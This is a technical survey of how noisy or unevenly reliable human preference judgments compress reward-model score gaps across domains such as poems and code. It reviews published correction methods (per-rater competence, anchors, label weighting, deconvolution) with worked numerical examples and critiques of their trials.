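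Li and colleagues also used as teachers language models that can read images. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong label 45.8% of the time. The learner still scored −201 (0 is best), compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped uniformly at the same rate. Most of the wrong labels were on pairs of nearly identical images, where the true gap is small and a wrong label misleads the learner little. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, yet the learner scored −158, much worse than the −22 it reached with uniform flips. The larger models had only one run each, so the second comparison is weak.

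The Bradley-Terry model implies some errors on close pairs even with a constant noise scale, so a high rate of wrong labels in a domain doesn't by itself predict compression. It matters whether the errors fall on close pairs or on pairs where one response is much better.

### Training on pairs chosen for their agreement

Researchers can also keep the labels unchanged and vary which pairs they train on. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used human comparisons of summaries, some judged by more than 20 people. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random, and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

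The table compares each reward model's scores with expert ratings of news article summaries, to see which qualities the model had learned. It gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
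| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Shrinking all of a reward model's gaps by the same factor would leave these correlations unchanged, so the differences must have another cause. Rewards from the model trained on the most agreed pairs correlate much more strongly with factual consistency than with relevance, while the reverse is true for the model trained on pairs with a range of agreement. This pattern, measured in real reward models, resembles the theoretical result that uneven reliability changes the relative weights of features.

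But agreement isn't the same as low noise here either. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much two summaries differ in quality. In the original data, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when a person had written one and a weaker model had written the other. Pairs with high agreement may contain more summaries with obvious factual faults. Choosing pairs by agreement therefore changes the content of the summaries along with the noise.

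Training on the set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and training on the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate. Discarding every disputed pair may therefore remove useful examples of small differences along with some noise.

### An early test with factuality

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) tested whether unreliable judgments distort the weights on particular features. They observe that learned rewards often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness, and argue that unreliable feedback is a major reason, since annotators may lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer properly.

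Their remedy adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. They tested it in a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable. The adjusted preference models assigned a higher value to important characteristics, such as factuality, than existing methods did.

A simple version of the adjustment shows why this would happen. Suppose a factual answer should score 1 point higher than a false one, but raters who can't check the facts have a noise scale of 3. They choose the factual answer 58% of the time, so the standard model learns a gap of 0.33. If the developer uses that noise scale in the formula for those comparisons, the model learns the correct gap of 1.

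The direction of the result agrees with the theory that noise leads reward models to under-reward features that are hard to judge. However, an increase in the learned value of factuality doesn't necessarily mean the new value is correct. If the raters' noise scale were 1.5, they would choose the factual answer 66% of the time, and a developer who assumed a noise scale of 3 would learn a gap of 2, twice the true one. Any correction that treats judgments of facts as unreliable will tend to raise the weight on facts, whether or not the assumption is right. Annotators' mistakes may also be systematic, as when a confident tone misleads them, and a larger noise scale doesn't describe that kind of error.

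Later work has developed parts of this idea. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, because an evaluator who judges consistently may still give misleading feedback if one of those beliefs is false. It also analyses when the evaluator's values remain ambiguous even with such a model. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models and other methods to simulate unreliable demonstrations and comparisons. They conclude that improving the demonstrations matters more in these conditions than training on preferences.

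Other methods estimate reliability from the comparisons themselves. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* learns rewards and each worker's reliability together, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* learns a weight for each comparison. The second method can recover the rewards only because it assumes that most comparisons are reliable. This assumption is reasonable for a dataset with some careless workers, but it might fail for a domain that nearly everyone finds hard to judge.

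### The missing experiment

None of these tests holds the true reward fixed and varies only the amount of random noise across domains. *The Expertise Problem* provides part of the framework for such a test by formalising feedback whose reliability depends on the teacher and on how well that teacher knows the relevant part of the task. A direct test on language models would need a known true reward, which could be a formula based on measurable features or the scores of an existing reward model treated as the truth.

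The researchers would collect pairs of poems and pairs of programs with the same distribution of true gaps, and have simulated raters judge them. They would train the same reward model several times, changing only the noise scales. They would also swap the noise between the two domains to separate the effect of noise from the effect of content. In another condition, they would spread the same share of wrong labels evenly, as Li and colleagues did for robots. The table gives the gap that theory predicts for pairs with a true gap of 1, both when the network learns separate weights for each domain and when it learns a single set for both.

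| Condition | Noise scale for code | Noise scale for poems | Separate weights: code | Separate weights: poems | Shared weights: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisier poems | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Noisier code | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Same errors, spread evenly | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A real network would probably fall somewhere between the last two possibilities, and where it fell would show how strongly noise in one domain affects rewards in another. The researchers should fit a line that predicts learned gaps from true gaps in each domain, since ranking accuracy would not detect the compression.

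Comparing raw reward gaps across separately trained models would also mislead if the models' units differ. Afsharrad and colleagues report that when a standard Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.8 higher on average, compared with 0.5 for their own model. Some of that difference may come from the scale of the rewards, because their method penalises large cut-offs between preference levels, which also keeps the rewards smaller. The proposed experiment would avoid this problem by using the ratio between the slopes for poems and code within one model.

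To test how well a reward model learns feature weights, researchers could define a true reward with known weights on originality and grammar, and simulate raters who judge originality less reliably in poems than in other writing. They could then check whether the model under-rewards originality in poems and whether the error spreads to other writing.

The last step would be to train language models on each learned reward and score their output in each domain with the true reward. With a KL penalty, the language model should improve less on poems when the raters of poems are noisier. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should remove most of that difference if the noise has only shrunk the gaps between the responses' scores. If the difference remains, the noise has probably changed the order of the responses or added random error to their scores.

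## Trials of corrections that model noise per rater, group or response

A developer who suspects that some judgments are noisier than others can estimate the noise along with the rewards. Most published methods estimate how noisy each rater is. They help when careful and careless people judge the same material, but they don't correct compression in a domain that everyone finds hard to judge. A method that estimates the noise of each response could correct this compression, but in its trials on real data, the extra labels it needs came from AI systems instead of people.

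### A noise scale for each rater

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* gives each rater a competence β, which is the inverse of their noise scale:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × g)).

A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one with β = 0 guesses, and one with β = −1 tends to pick the worse response. The method learns the competences and the rewards together by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current estimates to give each comparison a number κ, which turns the second step into a least-squares problem. If h is the current estimate of β × g, then κ = tanh(h/2) / (2h). The second step updates each rater's competence to

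β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²),

where d is the current reward of the response the rater chose minus the reward of the other one. A similar calculation updates the rewards.

Suppose the rewards are already correct, every reward gap is 1, and a rater picks the better response 62% of the time. Starting from β = 1, the first update gives 0.53 and the second 0.50, the right value for a noise scale of 2.

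Choices depend only on β × g, so the method must fix the overall scale by convention. After each round, it shifts the rewards to average zero, divides them by their root mean square, and multiplies every competence by that same root mean square. For example, rewards of −2, 0 and 2 with a competence of 0.5 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with a competence of 0.82, and the predicted choices stay the same.

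This convention sets one unit for the whole dataset, so it doesn't put two domains on a common scale. If the same people judge poems and programs but are twice as noisy on the poems, the method attributes their less decisive choices to smaller reward gaps between the poems, because each rater has only one β. If different people judge the two domains, the method can't distinguish noisy raters from small gaps using the choices alone, so its mild penalties on large rewards and unusual competences determine how much it attributes to each.

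The researchers tested the method on 250,249 judgments of which of two photographed people was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the Bradley-Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs, which may have left little noise to correct. On 11,763 judgments of which passage was harder to read, the new method scored 69.59% and Bradley-Terry 68.04%. CrowdBT, an older method that assumes each worker reverses some choices, at a rate that differs between workers, did slightly better than both at 70.02%.

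Methods that model worker competence had a clearer advantage over Bradley-Terry when the researchers added artificial workers who guessed, always picked the same side or deliberately chose wrongly. As these workers grew to 44% of the pool, the Bradley-Terry rankings deteriorated much more. But these tests measure only the order of the items, so they can't show whether the methods restore compressed gaps between scores. Each photograph or passage also had its own score, whereas a reward model must score text that nobody has judged.

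Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, instead assume that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with probability q and otherwise picks at random. When q is 0.8, this is equivalent to flipping 10% of the labels at random, so the rater picks the better response only 90% of the time even when the gap is 8. A rater with a noise scale of 2 would pick it 98% of the time at the same gap. A developer who uses the wrong description of rater noise can identify the unreliable raters correctly and still learn the wrong gaps.

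The method gives less weight to choices that look like guesses. If the probability q that a rater makes an informed choice is 0.8, and the current estimate of the gap between the two items' scores is 2, a choice of the better item gets a weight of 0.88 and a choice of the worse one gets 0.49. In a test where unscreened raters compared compressed images, the method ranked the original image first, while the two comparison methods did not.

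### A noise scale that depends on the rater's characteristics

Many raters judge too few pairs for a developer to estimate a personal noise scale. Liu, Lu and Sun instead predict it from characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. The log odds of choosing A over B are

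(c + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …) × g.

The x's are the rater's characteristics, the γ's are unknown weights, and c is a known function of the characteristics. The expression in brackets is the inverse of the noise scale. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a pretrained language model.

Fitting this model is difficult because it multiplies two sets of unknown weights, the reward weights and the γ's. If either set is held fixed, finding the best values of the other is a standard problem with no false optima. The algorithm therefore alternates between small steps that improve the reward weights and small steps that improve the γ's. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that its estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, provided the starting values are close enough to the true ones.

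The model is identifiable only if c is not zero for everyone. Without c, doubling every γ and halving every reward weight would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Including c in the bracket prevents this, because doubling every γ then no longer doubles the whole sum. In the trial, c was one of the characteristics, with its weight fixed at 1. A developer could add the domain to the list of characteristics, but the model could then distinguish noisy judgments of poems from small reward gaps between poems only by assuming that the same reward weights apply to poems and programs.

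The trial used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Raters aged 55 to 64 had a γ of 0.283 relative to the baseline age group. The value was 0.203 for raters somewhat familiar with language models and −0.079 for those unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluency in English added only 0.009. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret higher values as greater rationality, but a group could also score higher because its members have stronger preferences or tastes closer to those of the whole pool.

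The reported confidence intervals also look too narrow. For ages 35 to 44, the interval is 0.183 to 0.192. Even if every comparison had come from that age group, an interval that narrow would require typical reward gaps of about 4, but the two example gaps in the paper are 0.02 and 1.5.

Liu, Lu and Sun also use the uncertainty in the rewards to make best-of-N selection more cautious. Their pessimistic rule subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each score and picks the response with the highest result. Suppose one response scores 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6, and another scores 1.2 with a standard error of 0.2. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors leaves 0.32 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so the rule picks the second.

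To test the rule, they generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected answers with a separate, stronger reward model. Pessimistic selection did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four versions of best-of-N and five values of N. The gains were small. For example, with 128 candidates, pessimistic selection scored 249.7 and ordinary best-of-N scored 244.3. Ordinary best-of-N scored 294.7 with only 40 candidates, so the larger pool made the final choice worse. The winner's curse can have this effect when a reward model has large errors.

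Both selection rules used the same reward model, which already allowed for differences between raters. The trial therefore supports caution about uncertain scores, but it doesn't show that modelling the raters' noise improved the scores. Showing that would require a comparison with a reward model that assumes a constant noise scale.

### An offset and a slope for each rater

Numerical ratings can also differ because people use the scale differently. One rater may give a decent answer 80 out of 100 while another gives it 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this with a straight line for each rater:

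rating = slope × reward + offset + random error.

The method trains one reward model on everyone's preferences, fits a line to each rater's ratings by least squares, and then moves each slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The final slope is

w × the rater's own slope + (1 − w) × the average slope, where w = τ² / (τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of true slopes between raters, and V is the error variance of this rater's fitted slope. The weight w is therefore the slope's reliability ratio.

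This shrinkage matters most for raters with few ratings, because one careless rating can change a slope fitted to five ratings much more than one fitted to 80. Suppose the average slope is 2, true slopes have a variance of 1, and one rater's own ratings give a slope of 6. If the rater gave five ratings, V might be 4, so w would be 0.2 and the final slope would be 2.8. With 80 similar ratings, V would be 0.25, so w would be 0.8 and the final slope would be 5.2.

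Raj tested how well each approach predicted new ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, each with at least six ratings.

| Prediction method | Root-mean-square error (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Reward scores without calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The full method reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single line, and separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%. Much of the improvement comes from knowing which raters are generous or harsh, since part of it remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. The method also reduced the error on PluriHarms by 9.66%, but it made predictions of coherence ratings worse for two of three reward models built on Llama-type language models.

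The method estimates how raters use the scale, not how noisy they are. A rater who hedges will have a shallow slope, but so will one whose tastes the reward model measures poorly. The method also leaves the reward model unchanged, so it can't restore differences between poems that the reward model failed to learn. Any upward-sloping line preserves the order of the scores, and the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% both with shrinkage and with a single line.

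The size of the gaps can still matter when a developer trains a language model on the scores. In one such test, Raj found that quality, as measured by a separate judge, collapsed under the uncorrected reward once the KL divergence from the starting model reached 1, but did not collapse under the corrected reward.

Separating harsh raters from bad responses requires overlap in what the raters score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a model from educational testing to 6,312 ratings of summaries by 15 raters. It estimates the quality of each summary, along with each rater's severity and tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. Correcting for these habits changed the ranking of some of the summarization systems. The correction was possible because most raters scored summaries from all 19 sources for each article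 they saw. If one group had rated only poems and another only programs, low scores for the poems could have meant either harsh raters or bad poems.

### Two absolute judgments of each response

The method from Fang and colleagues estimates a mean reward r and a noise scale s for each response. Comparisons alone can't identify both, so the method adds two yes-or-no judgments, called anchors. These record whether a response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 2 and a rater's impression follows a normal distribution, the chances of clearing them are Φ(r/s) and Φ((r − 2)/s). Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to these two pass rates. Then

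s = 2 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = s × z₁.

A response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its noise scale is 1 and its mean reward is 1. If the pass rates are 69% and 31%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the noise scale is 2 but the mean reward is still 1.

The table extends the example to two programs and two poems with the same true gap.

| Response | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Noise scale | Mean reward |
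|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker program | 84% | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| Better program | 99.9% | 84% | 1 | 3 |
| Weaker poem | 69% | 31% | 2 | 1 |
| Better poem | 93% | 69% | 2 | 3 |

A Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons alone would learn a gap of 2.46 for the programs and 1.15 for the poems, as in the earlier example with normal errors. The anchors recover a gap of 2 for both, provided each bar represents the same quality in both domains.

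When a response nearly always clears a bar, a small change in how often it does so can change the estimates a lot. If the better program cleared the low bar 99% of the time instead of 99.9%, its estimated noise scale would be 1.5 and its reward 3.5. In practice, a network predicts r and s from the text and learns from the anchors and comparisons together, so it can pool information from similar responses.

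Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Three contain human judgments, and in the fourth, PersonalLLM, the votes are scores from ten existing reward models. The table shows how often reward models built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranked RewardBench pairs correctly. The Gaussian model estimates r and s from comparisons alone. The anchors came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from one of two DeepSeek language models, Pro and Flash.

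| Training data | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

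Skywork anchors gave the best result on three datasets and tied for best with DeepSeek Pro anchors on PersonalLLM. With an 8-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on MultiPref from 72.6% to 82.9%. On HelpSteer2, the best anchored model reached 88.8%, barely above the 88.2% of the Gaussian model without anchors.

The reward models may have improved simply because they learned from stronger ones. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. Copying the judge can't explain every result, because one model trained with anchors from the 81.7% judge reached 83.8%. But combining human votes with a judge's opinions could improve accuracy even if the network didn't estimate noise. Fang and colleagues don't report a Bradley-Terry model that learns from the same anchors, which would have separated the effect of the anchors from the effect of modeling noise.

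AI anchors also don't measure the noise that the theory requires. The method depends on knowing how often a human rater's impression would clear each threshold. The DeepSeek judges ran on a setting that removes most randomness from their answers, and Fang and colleagues turned each response's score into fixed pass-or-fail labels at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The network can therefore learn how hard the judge's verdict is to predict from the text, which may have little to do with how noisy human ratings are. If the judge scores poems too close together, the anchors will reproduce that compression.

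In the paper's simulation, the anchors came from the same distribution of impressions as the comparisons. Under that condition, the method recovered both the rewards and the noise scales better than the Gaussian model, even with up to 40% of the anchors corrupted. Repeating the trial with human anchors would test whether this holds for real raters.

Fang and colleagues also found that best-of-N chose better responses when they subtracted part of the noise scale from the reward. This subtraction could bring under-rewarding back if a developer used it to choose between domains. For example, at the 25th percentile of each distribution, the better program in the table scores 2.3 and the equally good poem scores 1.7.

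### Giving unreliable labels less weight

Other methods keep the standard formula but give less weight to labels that seem unreliable. RGPO, from Huang and colleagues, first estimates a table for each annotator showing how likely they are to choose A, choose B or declare a tie, given each possible true preference. This can capture habits such as overusing ties. The method alternates between estimating the true preferences from the tables and updating the tables from those estimates. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the correct label.

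RGPO then drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and weights the rest by how strongly reliable annotators agree. It adds up the reliability of the annotators on each side, calculates the entropy H of the split (0 for unanimity and 1 for an even division), and sets the weight to

½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1),

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. If five annotators are equally reliable and λ is 0.5, a three-to-two vote gets a weight of 0.53, a four-to-one vote 0.75 and a unanimous vote 0.98. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

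Weighting can reduce random error. Suppose a developer averages two ratings of a response, with error variances of 1 and 4. With equal weights, the variance of the average is 1.25, which is worse than using the first rating alone. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 0.8.

But weighting doesn't undo compression. If raters choose the better of two poems 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1, and it stays at 1 if the loss for that pair is multiplied by a half or a tenth. Putting the correct noise scale of 2 into the formula raises the gap to 2. In practice, weighting can widen the difference between domains, because a language model trained for a limited time will learn less from the poems if their labels carry less weight.

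Weighting also makes a noisy domain less influential when the network can't learn separate preferences for each domain. Suppose the correct weight on ornate language is 2 in stories and −1 in advertising copy, and raters have a noise scale of 2 for stories and 1 for copy. Pairs in each domain differ by one unit of ornateness. With equal numbers of pairs, the two domains cancel out and a shared weight is 0. Counting each story label a quarter as much moves the shared weight to −0.57, so the reward model penalises ornate stories.

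Rescaling doesn't fully avoid this problem. With the correct noise scales in the formula, the shared weight is −0.37, because noisy labels still provide less information. A developer would need to model the noise and also let the network learn separate weights for stories and copy.

### Modelling labels that may be wrong

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the chance that each label is correct. Let η be an annotator's reliability and p the probability that the current language model gives to the recorded preference. The chance that the label is correct is

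w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training uses the recorded label with weight w and the reversed label with weight 1 − w. Suppose an annotator's reliability, η, is 0.9. If the current model favours the recorded choice by a gap of 2, w is 0.99. If it favours the other response by 2, w is 0.55, and if it favours the other response by 4, w is 0.14. In the last case, training pushes the language model mostly towards the response the annotator rejected. Each annotator's reliability then becomes the average w of their labels.

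This method models flipped labels, so unlike simple weighting, it can undo the compression that random flips cause. It can't undo the compression caused by a larger noise scale, which produces more errors on close pairs than on clear ones. It also assigns each annotator a single reliability, whether they are judging poems or programs.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length. The method raised this rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model and from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model.

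Their largest gain came on a dataset without annotator identities, where the rate for DPO rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. They treated all its labels as coming from one annotator, so differences between annotators can't explain the gain. On the same kind of data, label smoothing, a simpler technique that makes every label slightly less certain, sometimes did better.

The method relies on the language model to identify wrong labels. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. They warn that if the starting model is badly misaligned, the method could treat incorrect labels as correct. A model that is good at code but poor at poetry might therefore fix wrong labels on code while reversing correct labels on poems.

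*When Human Preferences Flip* models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the comparison instead of the annotator. It assumes that a rater first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that outside factors may then reverse the label. The method predicts the chance of a reversal from features of the comparison, and alternates between updating those predictions and updating the preferences. This comes closer to modelling unequal noise between domains, since the subject of a prompt could be one of the features.

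It has the same ambiguity as the other models, though, because frequent flips can make a large gap look like a small one. The features can separate the two cases only through assumptions about how they affect flips and rewards.

### Minorities who look like noise

These methods all estimate a rater's reliability from how well the rater agrees with other people or with a model trained on their judgments, so a rater who consistently wants something different can look unreliable.

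Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first response in every pair by a utility gap of 1, the rest prefer the second by the same gap, and everyone has a noise scale of 1. A Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.57, close to the average gap of 0.6. A model that fits a competence for each rater can give the minority a competence of −1 and learn a gap of 1. It then counts every minority vote for the second response as evidence for the first.

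The error is harder to notice because most minorities agree with the majority about many things. If a minority shares the majority's preference on three-quarters of the pairs and has the opposite preference on the rest, its members will side with the majority 62% of the time. Judged against the majority's rewards, they seem to have a noise scale of about 2, though they are as consistent as everyone else.

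Mistaking differences in taste for errors is a serious concern with preference data. Cao and colleagues' method rated most MultiPref annotators as reliable but gave a sizeable minority low reliability. Zhang and colleagues had read disputed pairs from the same dataset, and their reading suggested that most disputes come from individual preferences, so some of those annotators may simply like shorter answers. Huang and colleagues say that the preference they infer isn't meant to be the objectively correct answer. Their method still chooses a single label for each comparison and gives disputed comparisons less weight, whether the dispute comes from taste or from error. The concern is much weaker for questions with factual answers, such as which of two people is older.

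One correction is to learn a separate reward for each group, so that the model can represent a minority's tastes instead of treating them as mistakes. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, and demographic categories may not be enough to tell. Raj examined six characteristics of PRISM participants and found only one detectable link with the fitted lines, between gender and the offset, which explained 1.8% of the variation. Learning a reward for each person avoids the need for categories, but shrinkage pulls the estimates for people with few ratings towards the average, which mostly reflects the majority. The developer must also put the groups' rewards on a common scale before combining them, or the noisier group will lose influence again.

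A developer can also check whether a rater's log odds are a constant fraction of the majority's. In the example, a rater who was only noisier would have about half the majority's log odds on every pair, but the minority has the same log odds as the majority on three-quarters of the pairs and the opposite log odds on the rest. The developer could estimate a rater's competence separately for each topic, or for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where it lost, instead of testing one pair at a time. A clearly negative value for one kind of pair would be strong evidence of a different taste or a shared bias, since a larger noise scale can't reverse a preference.

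Repeated ratings are a more direct check. If every gap is 1, the consistent minority would repeat 61% of its choices, as the majority would, while raters who really had a noise scale of 2 would repeat only 53%. A developer would need about 150 repeated pairs to detect that difference for one rater, so pooling the repeats of all raters with low estimated reliability, or repeating pairs with large gaps, would be more practical. Cao and colleagues instead checked their estimates by adding random errors to copies of a dataset, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Random errors don't reflect a consistent taste, so this test couldn't show how the method treats a minority.

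## Deconvolution and other corrections that use known error rates

Methods that estimate noise and rewards from the same judgments can fail to separate the two. A developer can instead measure the noise separately, for example by having people rate some responses twice, and then remove its effect by calculation. This can help with unequal noise if the developer measures the noise in each domain, but not if they apply one average figure to all domains.

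### Recovering the distribution of true scores

Suppose an observed rating W is the sum of a true value X and an independent random error U. The errors blur the distribution of true values, and deconvolution reverses the blurring when the error distribution is known.

The calculation uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of X, written φ_X(t), is the average of e^(itX). If the distribution is symmetric around zero, this is simply the average of cos(tX). Small values of t describe the broad shape of the distribution and large values describe its fine detail. Because X and U are independent, their characteristic functions multiply:

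φ_W(t) = φ_X(t) × φ_U(t), so φ_X(t) = φ_W(t) / φ_U(t).

Suppose half the poems in a dataset are 1 point better than average, the other half are 1 point worse, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the recovered value with 10,000 ratings, one per poem.

| t | True values | Errors | Observed ratings | Standard error after division |
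|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.14 | −0.056 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.011 | −0.011 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −0.65 | 0.00034 | −0.00022 | 21 |

The sampling error in the observed ratings is about the same size in every row, but the division multiplies it by 1.6 at t = 1 and by about 3,000 at t = 4. A developer therefore has to ignore large values of t and lose the detail they describe. With a cut-off of 2, the recovered distribution has one broad hump in the middle. The two groups of poems appear only with a cut-off of about 3.

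Adding ratings reduces the standard error very slowly. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 400,000 ratings at t = 3 and about 440 million at t = 4. Normal errors are especially hard to remove because their distribution is very smooth, which makes its characteristic function fall towards zero very fast. Errors with the same variance but a sharply peaked Laplace distribution would multiply the sampling error at t = 4 by only 9.

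Repeated ratings can reveal the error distribution. Subtracting one rating of a poem from another cancels the true value and leaves the difference between the two errors. If the errors are symmetric, the characteristic function of this difference is φ_U(t)², and deconvolution divides by its square root. *On deconvolution with repeated measurements* (Delaigle, Hall and Meister, 2008) proves that two ratings per item can be enough to do as well as if the error distribution were known, provided that the distribution of true values is smooth enough compared with that of the errors. *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors* (Comte and Kappus, 2014) extends the approach to asymmetric errors.

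Averaging repeated ratings also makes the errors smaller. If the developer uses the same 10,000 ratings to rate 2,500 poems four times each and averages each poem's ratings, the standard error at t = 3 falls from 0.64 to 0.04. Delaigle and Meister (2008) prove in *Density estimation with heteroscedastic error* that averaging loses no information about the true distribution when the errors are normal.

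If some ratings are noisier than others and the developer assumes one error distribution for all of them, the recovered distribution can stay wrong no matter how many ratings are collected. Delaigle and Meister's estimator, which is designed for unequal noise, gives noisier ratings less influence on the fine detail of the recovered distribution. For normal errors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, a noisy rating gets about 2% of the weight of a precise one at frequency t = 2.

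Deconvolution recovers the distribution of true scores in a domain, but not the true score of any one response. In the example, a poem rated 0.5 above average has a 73% chance of belonging to the better group, even when the distribution is known perfectly. The method could show whether poems really vary less in quality than programs, but it could not label individual poems for training a reward model.

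Ratings on a five-point scale also break the usual assumptions of deconvolution, because the limits of the scale make the error depend on the true value. Even without those limits, if the error is one point up or down, each with a probability of 25%, its characteristic function is zero at t = π, so deconvolution can't divide by it there. *Density Deconvolution with Non-Standard Error Distributions* (2021) develops estimators for cases outside the usual assumptions.

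For a short scale, it is simpler to work with a table of how often each true score receives each rating. In the earlier example of one-point errors, a response with a true score of 5 is rated 5 in 75% of cases and 4 in 25%. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) explains that the observed distribution is a weighted average of the columns of this table, where the weights are the shares of responses with each true score. A developer who knows the table can solve for those shares.

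Two searches of arXiv found no study that applies deconvolution to reward model data or to scores from AI judges. The searches would have missed work that isn't on arXiv.

### Reliability from two ratings

A developer who needs only the amount of noise can estimate it from two ratings of the same response, without characteristic functions. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the covariance between the ratings equals the variance of the true values. With a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 for each rating, the reliability ratio is 0.5. A rater's stable taste counts as part of the true value if the same person gives both ratings, but differences in taste count as error if two people give them.

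The covariance between pairs of ratings provides a check on compression that comparisons cannot. Suppose this covariance is 1 for both programs and poems, so true quality varies equally in the two domains. If a reward model trained on comparisons gives scores with a variance of 1 for programs and 0.25 for poems, its gaps between poems are half the size they should be, and doubling them would fix that. But the check works only if raters use the scale the same way for both domains and the reward model detects quality equally well in both. A model that could not tell good poems from bad ones would also give them similar scores, and doubling those scores would not help.

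When noisy ratings are the input to an analysis, disattenuation divides the estimated slope by the reliability ratio. In Tribbia's simulation of language model users, the true effect was 1.0. The uncorrected estimate was 0.876, and dividing it by the reliability ratio of 0.861 gave 1.017. The correction also widened the confidence interval, from 0.788–0.955 to 0.915–1.109. Tribbia warns that this division is only approximate in a non-linear model such as the one simulated.

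A similar correction would make audits of reward models fairer when some domains have noisier ratings than others. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with ratings of programs and 0.5 with ratings of poems, and the ratings have reliability ratios of 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the corresponding ratio gives 0.78 and 0.71, so most of the apparent difference came from noise in the ratings.

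Simulation extrapolation, or SIMEX, works for models that have no simple correction formula. The analyst adds extra noise to the input, records how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise. Suppose a true slope of 1 appears as 0.5 because the error variance equals the variance of the true values. Doubling the error variance lowers the slope to 0.33, and tripling it lowers the slope to 0.25. Extending the correct curve through these points back to zero noise gives 1, but a quadratic curve gives only 0.75, so the result depends on which curve the analyst chooses.

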